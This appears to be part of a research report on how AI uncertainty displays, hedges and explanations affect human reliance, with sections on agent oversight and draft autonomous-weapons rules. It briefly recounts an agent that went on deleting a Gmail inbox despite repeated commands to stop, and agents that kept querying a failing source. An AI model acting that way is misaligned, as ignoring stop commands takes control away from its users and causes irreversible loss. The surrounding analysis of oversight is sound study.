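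People also check less when they expect a system to be right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. They described it to participants as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" without giving the percentage, and participants could learn more about its reliability from the feedback after each mission. To score a hit, participants had to accept a good plan and correctly say whether the information behind it was accurate.

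With a moderately detailed display, people made fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable. A full display removed this difference, so seeing the calculations kept the system's lower reliability from making people reject good advice. Even with the full display, however, people caught only 65% of the more reliable system's errors, compared with 76% of the less reliable system's. The 65% figure is uncertain because the more reliable system gave wrong advice on at most 12 missions, but the pattern is what the automation conundrum predicts.

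A description of a system's overall reliability and a confidence label on each case thus both change how willing people are to accept advice, but neither makes it easier to see what is wrong with a particular recommendation.

### Asking for more information

Air traffic controllers have said they would like explanations hidden but available on request. This could also help people use explanations better, since someone who asks for one presumably intends to read it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested the idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, by letting them choose the full or sparse display for each mission.

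Participants chose the full display on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although choosing it carried no penalty. Some never chose it, including about a quarter of the students in the second experiment. Those who varied their choice used it on missions they rated as more difficult. Raising the stakes by deducting more of the bonus for a mistake made no detectable difference.

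Letting participants choose the display did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them either display throughout. However, neither experiment found a significant difference in d′ between the displays when the researchers chose them, so participants had little accuracy to gain by choosing well. Tatasciore and colleagues mention another experiment in which people who requested information as needed decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. Providing information on request may therefore save time even if it does not prevent errors.

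In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

The effect of transparency also depends on the operator. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more transparency made decisions more accurate only for people with better attention control, the ability to concentrate on what is relevant and ignore the rest. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when some operators do not benefit.

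Extra information also seems to serve as a check on advice rather than a replacement for it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that it improved decisions only when the system also made a recommendation. They had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation, since people would then have to rely on the information.

### What the experiments say about situation awareness

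A person can accept the right advice without understanding the situation, so better decisions do not prove better situation awareness. Nine of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022 measured situation awareness. Some found that transparency improved it, and others found no effect.

The review sorts the experiments by what people had to do. In six of them people responded to proposals, in five they supervised automation and could take over, and in six they only watched. The case for transparency was strongest in the first group, where people generally judged the proposals better without more workload. But only one of those six experiments measured situation awareness, so the best evidence that transparency improves decisions provides almost no information about whether it works by improving awareness.

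The review also states that no study found less accurate decisions with more transparency. This is hard to reconcile with Tatasciore and colleagues' account of the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the review cites. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons in that experiment.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local volunteers. Four used experts, but two of these used car drivers, one used airline pilots and one used licensed nuclear operators. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Students may be less motivated than professionals, and they don't have years of experience to help them check a recommendation. They also get immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which professionals often lack.

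Findings on awareness are mixed partly because researchers measure it in different ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the task at unpredictable moments and ask participants questions with right and wrong answers, such as where the other vehicles are and what they will do next. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness on a scale after the task. The one experiment on proposals that measured awareness used both techniques, and transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART ratings.

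Such disagreements are normal, because people judge their own situation awareness badly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 14 systematic reviews, reports that self-ratings tend to follow how confident people feel, how hard they are working and how well the task turned out. For example, a student who accepts a correct recommendation without looking at the map may rate themselves highly after learning that the mission succeeded, even though they would have failed a question about the map.

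SAGAT has the better record. In one analysis, it detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These rates don't quite measure accuracy, because a test that correctly found no difference where researchers expected one would count as a failure. Much of the evidence also comes from Endsley, who devised SAGAT. Moens and colleagues still consider it the best method available, although reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb people's performance.

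The choice of situation awareness measure could even reverse the result of a study on uncertainty displays. An operator who learns that a forecast is doubtful knows more about the situation than one who takes it at face value, and should do better on a question about what might happen next. But the same operator might well rate their own awareness lower, because they now know how much is unclear.

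## Experiments with AI predictions, chatbots and agents

The students in the vehicle-selection experiments had 25 seconds per mission and could consult only the screen. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question has more time and can check the answer elsewhere. Researchers have studied this kind of advice in online experiments, varying how an AI system expressed uncertainty and how good the system was. People usually relied on the system less when it seemed unsure. Their decisions improved mainly when the expressed uncertainty matched the system's actual errors, or when people had a better source to turn to.

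### Hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer. Everyone could use the internet, and one group worked without AI. The others read answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and selected them so that half were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

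| Group | Same answer as the system | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the system and less confident in its answers, and raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

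Random hedges contain no information about which answers are wrong, so they probably helped because they led people to search for answers themselves. People who saw first-person hedges reported using their own internet search on 34% of the hedged answers, against 23% of the unhedged ones. Searching worked much better than trusting a system that was right half of the time, and the people without AI, nearly all of whom searched, did best. By the rule for when to judge a case for oneself, these participants should have checked every answer, so anything that made them check more was likely to help. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have wasted people's time.

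The nine-point gain in accuracy in this experiment was statistically significant, although *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites the experiment as finding no improvement. Experiments with other ways of expressing doubt have mostly failed to find a similar gain.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer urging people to verify it, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some gave hints instead of an answer. These changes reduced over-reliance, but they tended to reduce useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between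 the two, and only on the logic questions.

Bo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a search engine could not solve. This fits the explanation for the earlier result: doubt about an answer helps people who can find a better one, but can only make others more suspicious.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the search engine in future, although impersonal hedges had no such effect. A developer who adds honest hedges may therefore lose users to a competitor whose product never hedges.

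### Why the system is unsure

People interpreted first-person and impersonal hedges differently. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. This difference roughly matches the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which in principle call for different responses from an operator.

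Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people do respond differently. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI estimate with a range around it, and could then revise their own. Half had learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

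weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If someone first estimates $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and moves to $350,000, they have given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. People gave less weight to estimates with wider ranges, and the stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. Half saw only the range, and half also saw a rating of each kind of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". The extra ratings did not change average reliance. Among the people who saw them, the average weight of advice fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. Neither kind of uncertainty clearly affected reliance more than the other.

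In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with the help of AI. People relied on the AI less when it expressed uncertainty than when it expressed none, and uncertainty due to randomness in the data had a stronger effect than uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge. If anything, the gaps should have the stronger effect, because a person may be able to fill them, while the person's own guess is subject to the same randomness.

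The house-price results do not show that people are unable to use the distinction. In the first experiment, Holstein and colleagues made every AI estimate wrong by three-quarters of its stated margin, whichever label it had, so participants needed to know only the width of the range and were right to ignore the label. They also had only four facts about each house and no way to get more. Some operators can take a second reading or call a colleague, but nobody in either house-price experiment had to choose between such options.

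### Who is better at the task

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied the quality of the AI. Their 135 participants sorted blurry photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with one of three classifiers. One classifier performed well below the average person, one about equally well, and one better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

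Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no clear difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 75% of the time without seeing confidence would be right about 77% of the time seeing it with the best classifier, and about 70% with the worst. Participants improved on their first answers with all three classifiers, so showing confidence reduced the benefit of the worst classifier but did not eliminate it.

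The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence display may have misled people by showing high confidence when the classifier was wrong, like the overconfident aid in the worked calculation. Low accuracy alone does not explain why the display did harm, because people could have learned to disregard the pale shades if the shading had reliably reflected the chance of being right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that their experiment cannot separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. It also cannot separate the effect of showing confidence from that of showing the runner-up categories, which only the shaded display revealed.

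Even a good, well-calibrated AI system can fail to help if people do poorly on the same cases. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores led people to accept more of the AI's high-confidence advice but did not improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

### Words, steps and whole answers

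A chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs, most of them reliable. *U-Lens* (2026) describes the reader's task as locating the uncertainty, evaluating it and responding to it, and presents a design to help people do so. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful, so marking those parts seems an obvious improvement.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in an experiment with 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. They answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, or each word shaded red according to how improbable it had been for the model.

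The shaded words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% of questions to 73.0%. People accepted more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones (57% instead of 52%). The shading may have misled them, because a false claim in ordinary language can have very little red shading. In a related result, Holstein and colleagues report that programmers became more efficient when the code most likely to be wrong was highlighted, but not when the highlighting marked the code the model had been least likely to generate.

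The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, led people to check outside sources less often. Those who saw it clicked on the answer's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have checked the answer against the diagram instead, but the same model had produced both, so a mistake in one could easily appear in the other. A display that makes a system's uncertainty easier to inspect can therefore reduce independent checking.

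None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The model's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted the displays to be realistic, so they did not choose answers based on how good these estimates were.

### Numbers, colours and explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In the first, 100 people in five equal groups had to work out the missing panel in abstract visual puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. The group working without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the picture, or a probability for every option.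 These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The group shown probabilities had the highest score, 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that it would have scored 69.5% if the AI's answer had replaced the participant's whenever the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough. They worked out this policy after the experiment, so the calculation may overstate its benefit, but the result suggests that participants did not fully use the information in the display.

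Written explanations worked much better on logic questions from the law-school test. With 20 people in each group, those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader who follows the explanation has a good chance of finding a flaw that a probability would not reveal. On medical questions, the reader usually lacks a fact, and reading the model's reasoning more closely does not supply it.

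Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 people answered before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation.

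The choice between numbers and colours seems to depend on the scores at which the colours change. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people played customer service staff and matched emails to standard replies ranked by an AI. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

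| AI's scores for its first and second choices | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first case, the red light probably led people to rule out the correct reply. In the second, two yellow lights made the choices look equal, so people had to read the email and decide, whereas the numbers still showed which reply scored higher. These are only two emails, and one may have been harder than the other. Markus and colleagues also found a difference on a third email that they could not explain. Every participant saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than none. It does show how much a designer can influence a decision by choosing the score at which yellow turns to red.

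### Doubt in the right places

Poelitz and colleagues studied the effect of accurate hedges, whereas those in the medical experiment were random. In their puzzle task, a person can see a target pattern but not the available pieces, and tells an AI which piece to place where. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of this task and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. GPT-4.1 had made the moves, and about 36% of them were right.

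| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

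With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding accurate hedges helped further, and people detected errors about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

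The fourth row of the table shows a system that a developer could build today. The AI hedged whenever its own estimate was spread over many pieces, which flagged 29 wrong moves but also 13 right ones. People distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than with descriptions alone. They accepted far fewer of the right moves that had a hedge (49% instead of 87%) and slightly more of the wrong moves that had none (62% instead of 56%). The last difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people took the absence of a hedge to mean that a move was right.

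Better estimates would presumably bring the fourth row closer to the third. According to Holstein and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues first checked their estimates against the right answers, and people performed better with uncertainty information in all three of their experiments.

The puzzle also shows why a model's uncertainty estimates can fail to reveal its errors. Vaguer instructions appropriately raised the models' uncertainty. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely affected the models' uncertainty. A model often assigned nearly as much confidence to a wrong lookalike as it had to the right piece, instead of spreading its confidence across the similar pieces.

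The models seldom asked for clarification, even when they were unsure. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. A wrong puzzle piece does little harm, but an agent that guesses what an instruction means may work for hours on the wrong task.

### Agents that work for hours

A score for each answer suits a conversation in which the user reads every answer before anything happens. Agents often act without anyone reading each step. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) explains that this leaves people fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. In one example, a coding agent wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the code shipped in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

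An operator also cannot work out how likely a whole run is to be free of mistakes from the scores for its steps alone, because that depends on whether the mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose that an agent takes ten steps and is 95% sure of each, and that this figure is perfectly calibrated. If mistakes occur independently, about 60% of its runs will contain none. If all the mistakes come from misunderstanding the request, they will fall in the same 5% of runs, and the other 95% will contain none. If no run has more than one mistake, only 50% will be free of them, yet the operator would see the same ten scores in all three cases.

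Averaging confidence across steps makes the problem worse. An agent that is 99% sure of 19 steps and 50% sure of another has an average confidence of 97%, but if mistakes are independent, it has only a 41% chance of completing all 20 without a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention work on reasoning that uses the lowest confidence of any step instead, which would at least point the operator to the weak step.

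*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of single steps from that of whole runs. If runs are given a reliability score of 70%, then 70% of them should eventually succeed, and this should hold separately at every point where someone might check the score. The second condition matters because the mix of unfinished runs changes over time. If the easy tasks finish within 20 steps, the runs still going at step 50 are mostly hard ones, and a score that was accurate at the start may by then be too high. The scores are also hard to test, because developers often can't tell whether a step was right until the task is over.

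An operator mostly needs to know when to look. Agents today usually ask for confirmation at the end, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which proposes scheduling confirmations during the task so as to minimise the total time. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let c be the time a check takes, M the average time between mistakes, and T the time between checks. Checking uses up c/T of each minute. If each check catches any mistake, an average mistake wastes T/2 minutes of work, which comes to T/(2M) per minute. The total is lowest when

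T = √(2cM).

If a check takes one minute and the agent makes a mistake every 50 minutes, the operator should check every ten minutes. If the work becomes four times as risky, they should check every five. An estimate of the agent's reliability can therefore help set the time of the next check, even if it doesn't appear on the screen.

This calculation counts only wasted time, so it does not apply to irreversible actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes an agent that began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Under the rule for when to judge for oneself, an error that serious justifies a check beforehand, even when the agent is fairly sure. It also justifies a stop button that works regardless of what the agent is doing.

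An agent can also decide when to involve someone. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) surveys methods for this, including one that estimates how many different things the user could have meant and asks only when they differ enough, and another that penalises redundant questions. Benchmarks test whether a model can choose correctly between using a tool, asking the user, answering, and saying that it cannot answer, but not whether a busy person reads the question properly or gives a useful reply.

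A model that recognises a problem may still fail to act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that kept searching a failing source. The agents judged its results useless, often correctly, but rarely stopped even after five useless results in a row. Neither permission to stop nor a limited budget changed this, but an explicit rule about when to stop seems to have made a difference for two of the models. A developer who wants an agent to pause after five useless results should therefore write ordinary software that counts them and halts the agent, rather than rely on the agent's judgement. The same software could alert the operator.

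### From volunteers to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students. The people who answered medical questions were not doctors, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. A doctor would know more of the answers, so a low-confidence warning would be more useful in cases where the doctor is better than the AI. But a doctor might also notice many of the errors without a warning, and we can't tell from experiments with laypeople which effect is larger. The results from pilots who saw an icing system's confidence are better evidence about professionals, even though that system was nothing like a chatbot.

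Professionals also use the same system for months, whereas most of these volunteers saw between eight and 16 cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of a system's advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. A radiologist who has seen a system be right 500 times may therefore pay less attention to its stated uncertainty than a volunteer who first used it ten minutes ago.

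Time pressure is a bigger obstacle. In the medical experiment with hedges, people spent about two minutes on each question, and the hedges probably worked by prompting some of them to search the internet. An emergency dispatcher doesn't have time to do that, but a hedge might still prompt a quicker check, such as another question to the caller.

These experiments also provide little evidence about situation awareness. They mostly measured agreement, accuracy and confidence, and answering a yes-or-no question doesn't require keeping track of a developing situation. The puzzle experiment comes closest, because participants had to work out what the AI had done. A precise description of the piece cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although they thought the AI sounded just as confident. Adding accurate hedges cut it by another 21 points. About half of the improvement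 therefore came from telling people what the system had done, without any expression of uncertainty.

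## What draft treaties, laws and military policy require

The manufacturer usually decides what operators see at work, within any limits the law or the customer sets, whereas researchers decide what participants see in an experiment. Official texts show what governments want operators to know, but not whether that knowledge helps them.

Such a text can require three kinds of knowledge. They are easy to confuse because drafters use words like "understand" and "transparent" for all three. For the Copenhagen dispatchers, they would mean the following.

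| Demand | What the dispatchers would get |
|---|---|
| General understanding | A course explaining that the software processes the call and estimates the chance of a cardiac arrest |
| Limits before use | A manual stating that about four alerts in five are false, and on which kinds of call the software does worse |
| Uncertainty during use | The estimated chance for the present call, on the screen |

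The United Nations' draft rules on autonomous weapons, American military policy and the European Union's AI Act all call for a general understanding of a system and some knowledge of its limits. None of them clearly requires the system to show its uncertainty case by case. Training and paperwork can meet the first two demands, but showing uncertainty during use requires a different display and a system whose estimates are worth showing.

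### The UN's rolling text

States negotiate over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text and decides by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

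Most of the measures it lists under that heading are limits people set before an attack. Those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the target types, area, duration and number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement.

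Limits like these can partly substitute for knowing how uncertain a weapon's AI is. If a commander confines a weapon for 20 minutes to a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, the uncertainty about each target matters less. Like the emergency shutdown on the hydrogen ship, the limit still works when the AI's output is wrong but has a high confidence score. But it protects civilians only if the commander is right that there are none in the area.

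The draft is vaguer about who has to understand the weapon. States are to ensure that its capabilities and limitations "are understood" by testing the weapon and by training and instructing its operators and those in the chain of command, but the draft does not specify who must understand them. The training clause implies that operators and commanders should. A state could still argue that it complies if its engineers know the weapon's weaknesses and its operators have attended a course. Tracing would not allow this, because it requires the person who accepts responsibility to be the one who understands the system.

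Two other clauses are more relevant to what the operator's screen shows. Under them, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. But a weapon that never showed its uncertainty could comply, because a screen that reads only "enemy tank" is understandable.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clauses on interfaces and training. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it called users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Functional understanding presumably means knowing how a weapon behaves, but that knowledge would not tell an operator which particular targets are doubtful.

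### Four deleted words

An earlier draft included a paragraph under which states should ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December version omitted it. Human Rights Watch objected that these qualities are essential to meaningful human control over the use of force, and asked for the paragraph to be restored.

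The December draft kept part of the idea, since people still had to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, but it had no obvious replacement for reliability, traceability and explainability. Even the full phrase would not have required a confidence display. Predictability and reliability describe how a weapon behaves over many uses, and a state can use logs to provide traceability and explanations after an attack. The phrase would have helped indirectly, because a developer who has to show that a weapon is predictable must find out where it fails, and the same tests could be used to calibrate a display.

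After the December draft, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text from June 2026, draft reports from July and September, and a final report. According to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the four qualities returned in the July draft, this time applied to the weapon's operation and functioning.

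The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records its chair's summary of the result, which was that people must be able to understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. The summary does not mention the four qualities, and Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The four qualities in the July draft may therefore not be in the final report.

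### Judgement before an attack or during it

In the final week, delegates argued at length over whether to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The wording affects what an operator would need to see. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, records the reasons. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan preferred the old phrase because "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself.

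The chair's compromise allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determined from an attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Norway replied that this seemed to make it enough to decide before activation. The laws of war also require constant care during an attack, so people may have to reassess when circumstances change. Norway wanted the text to require that people remain able to act on such a reassessment.

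Singapore had already objected to similar wording from Ireland because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC took a position between the two, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

Information about a system's limits can be enough if commanders only have to make a decision before launch. Reassessing that decision during use requires more, because a commander cannot respond to a change they don't know about. Norway's wording would therefore have provided the best legal basis for showing uncertainty during use, although Norway did not mention displays. Singapore's objection is convincing for weapons that act within seconds, but much less convincing for a weapon that circles over a town for hours.

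The report, which was adopted without a vote, uses the phrase "control and human judgement". Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it believes the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon covers any combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, the components involved may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine the combination in advance. In that case, a manual cannot describe the limits of every combination. A person or part of the network would have to tell the operator at the time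 that the identification of the target depends on a doubtful radar reading.

### Why the United States rejects "human control"

In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States holds that the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters, such as in telling civilians from combatants. It also holds that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the mission, since a defence against drones may need less human input than a weapon that hunts for targets in a city. In its view, fixed standards would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore those standards, and too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators.

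The evidence on displays supports the point about variety, since a warning that helps a driver may be useless to someone with two seconds to act. This is a reason not to require the same degree of control everywhere. States could still require developers to disclose where a weapon's outputs are uncertain, to whoever can use the information, without fixing how much control anyone must have.

"Good faith" creates a different problem because it depends on what someone knew at the time, so a screen that hides the system's uncertainty makes the standard easier to meet. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, apparently believed the symbol on their screen. "Care" might extend to the people who designed the screen, though this is not explicit in the phrase. Pakistan made a related objection in September, when it distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity,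 the ability to act. The distinction matters because a commander could be diligent and still be using a weapon that nobody was able to restrain.

The Lieber Institute's article questions how well flexible standards hold up under pressure. It describes accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of human targets. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the system reportedly had a 10% error rate. At that pace, an operator could approve up to 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Knowing the error rate counts as understanding the system's limits, but it doesn't show the operator which targets are wrong. A confidence score might have helped operators find some of the errors, but only if they were free to spend more than 20 seconds on doubtful cases. The article notes that Israel's rules differed markedly from American doctrine.

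### No treaty yet

The convention's member states met in November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch had judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

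The conference did not authorise treaty negotiations. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States, Russia and others were able to block them because the convention works by consensus. Instead, the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it will be binding. The clauses on interfaces and training are not yet in force, but the experts still have two years to make them more specific.

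### The Pentagon's directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and the Lieber Institute's May 2026 article still treats the 2023 version as current.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is more specific about the operator's interface than the UN draft is. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives them feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions.

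"Status" more naturally means whether the weapon is armed, which mode it is in and whether its parts are working, though it could be read to include uncertainty. During the Tornado shooting, a status panel could have shown that every component was working, because the software was applying its broad criteria correctly.

Another clause comes closer by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The weapon must therefore act on one of its own limits, as Boeing's redesigned MCAS does when the two sensors disagree. But leaving the permitted area is much easier to detect than misidentifying a target. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher with high confidence inside that area, nothing triggers a request for operator input.

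A weapon could therefore comply with the directive without ever showing how uncertain it was in each case, as long as its operators had the required training and it passed the required tests, which must be realistic. Those tests may protect people more than the interface clause does.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it lists as high-risk software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, along with software for hiring. The Copenhagen alert would fall under the Act's high-risk rules once the relevant duties begin. Amendments in 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

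Article 13 covers what the provider (usually the developer) must tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that affect that accuracy. This is the most detailed requirement in any of these texts to explain a system's limits before use.

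Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare that level, and the measures used, in the instructions. The provider of the Copenhagen software could truthfully declare either that it classified 97% of calls correctly or that 17.8% of its alerts were right. A dispatcher who read only the first figure would greatly overestimate how likely an alert is to be right. The article does not mention calibration, so a provider might report high accuracy without checking calibration.

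Article 14 deals with human oversight while the system is in use. The provider must enable the people in charge to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement would have helped the clerk who could not change the hiring software's results.

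The Copenhagen software could probably comply with Articles 13 to 15 without ever showing its probability. If the manual gave the 17.8% figure, a dispatcher could correctly interpret an alert as a sign that cardiac arrest is fairly unlikely but much more likely than on an ordinary call, and could also ignore the alert. The articles don't expressly entitle dispatchers to anything more.

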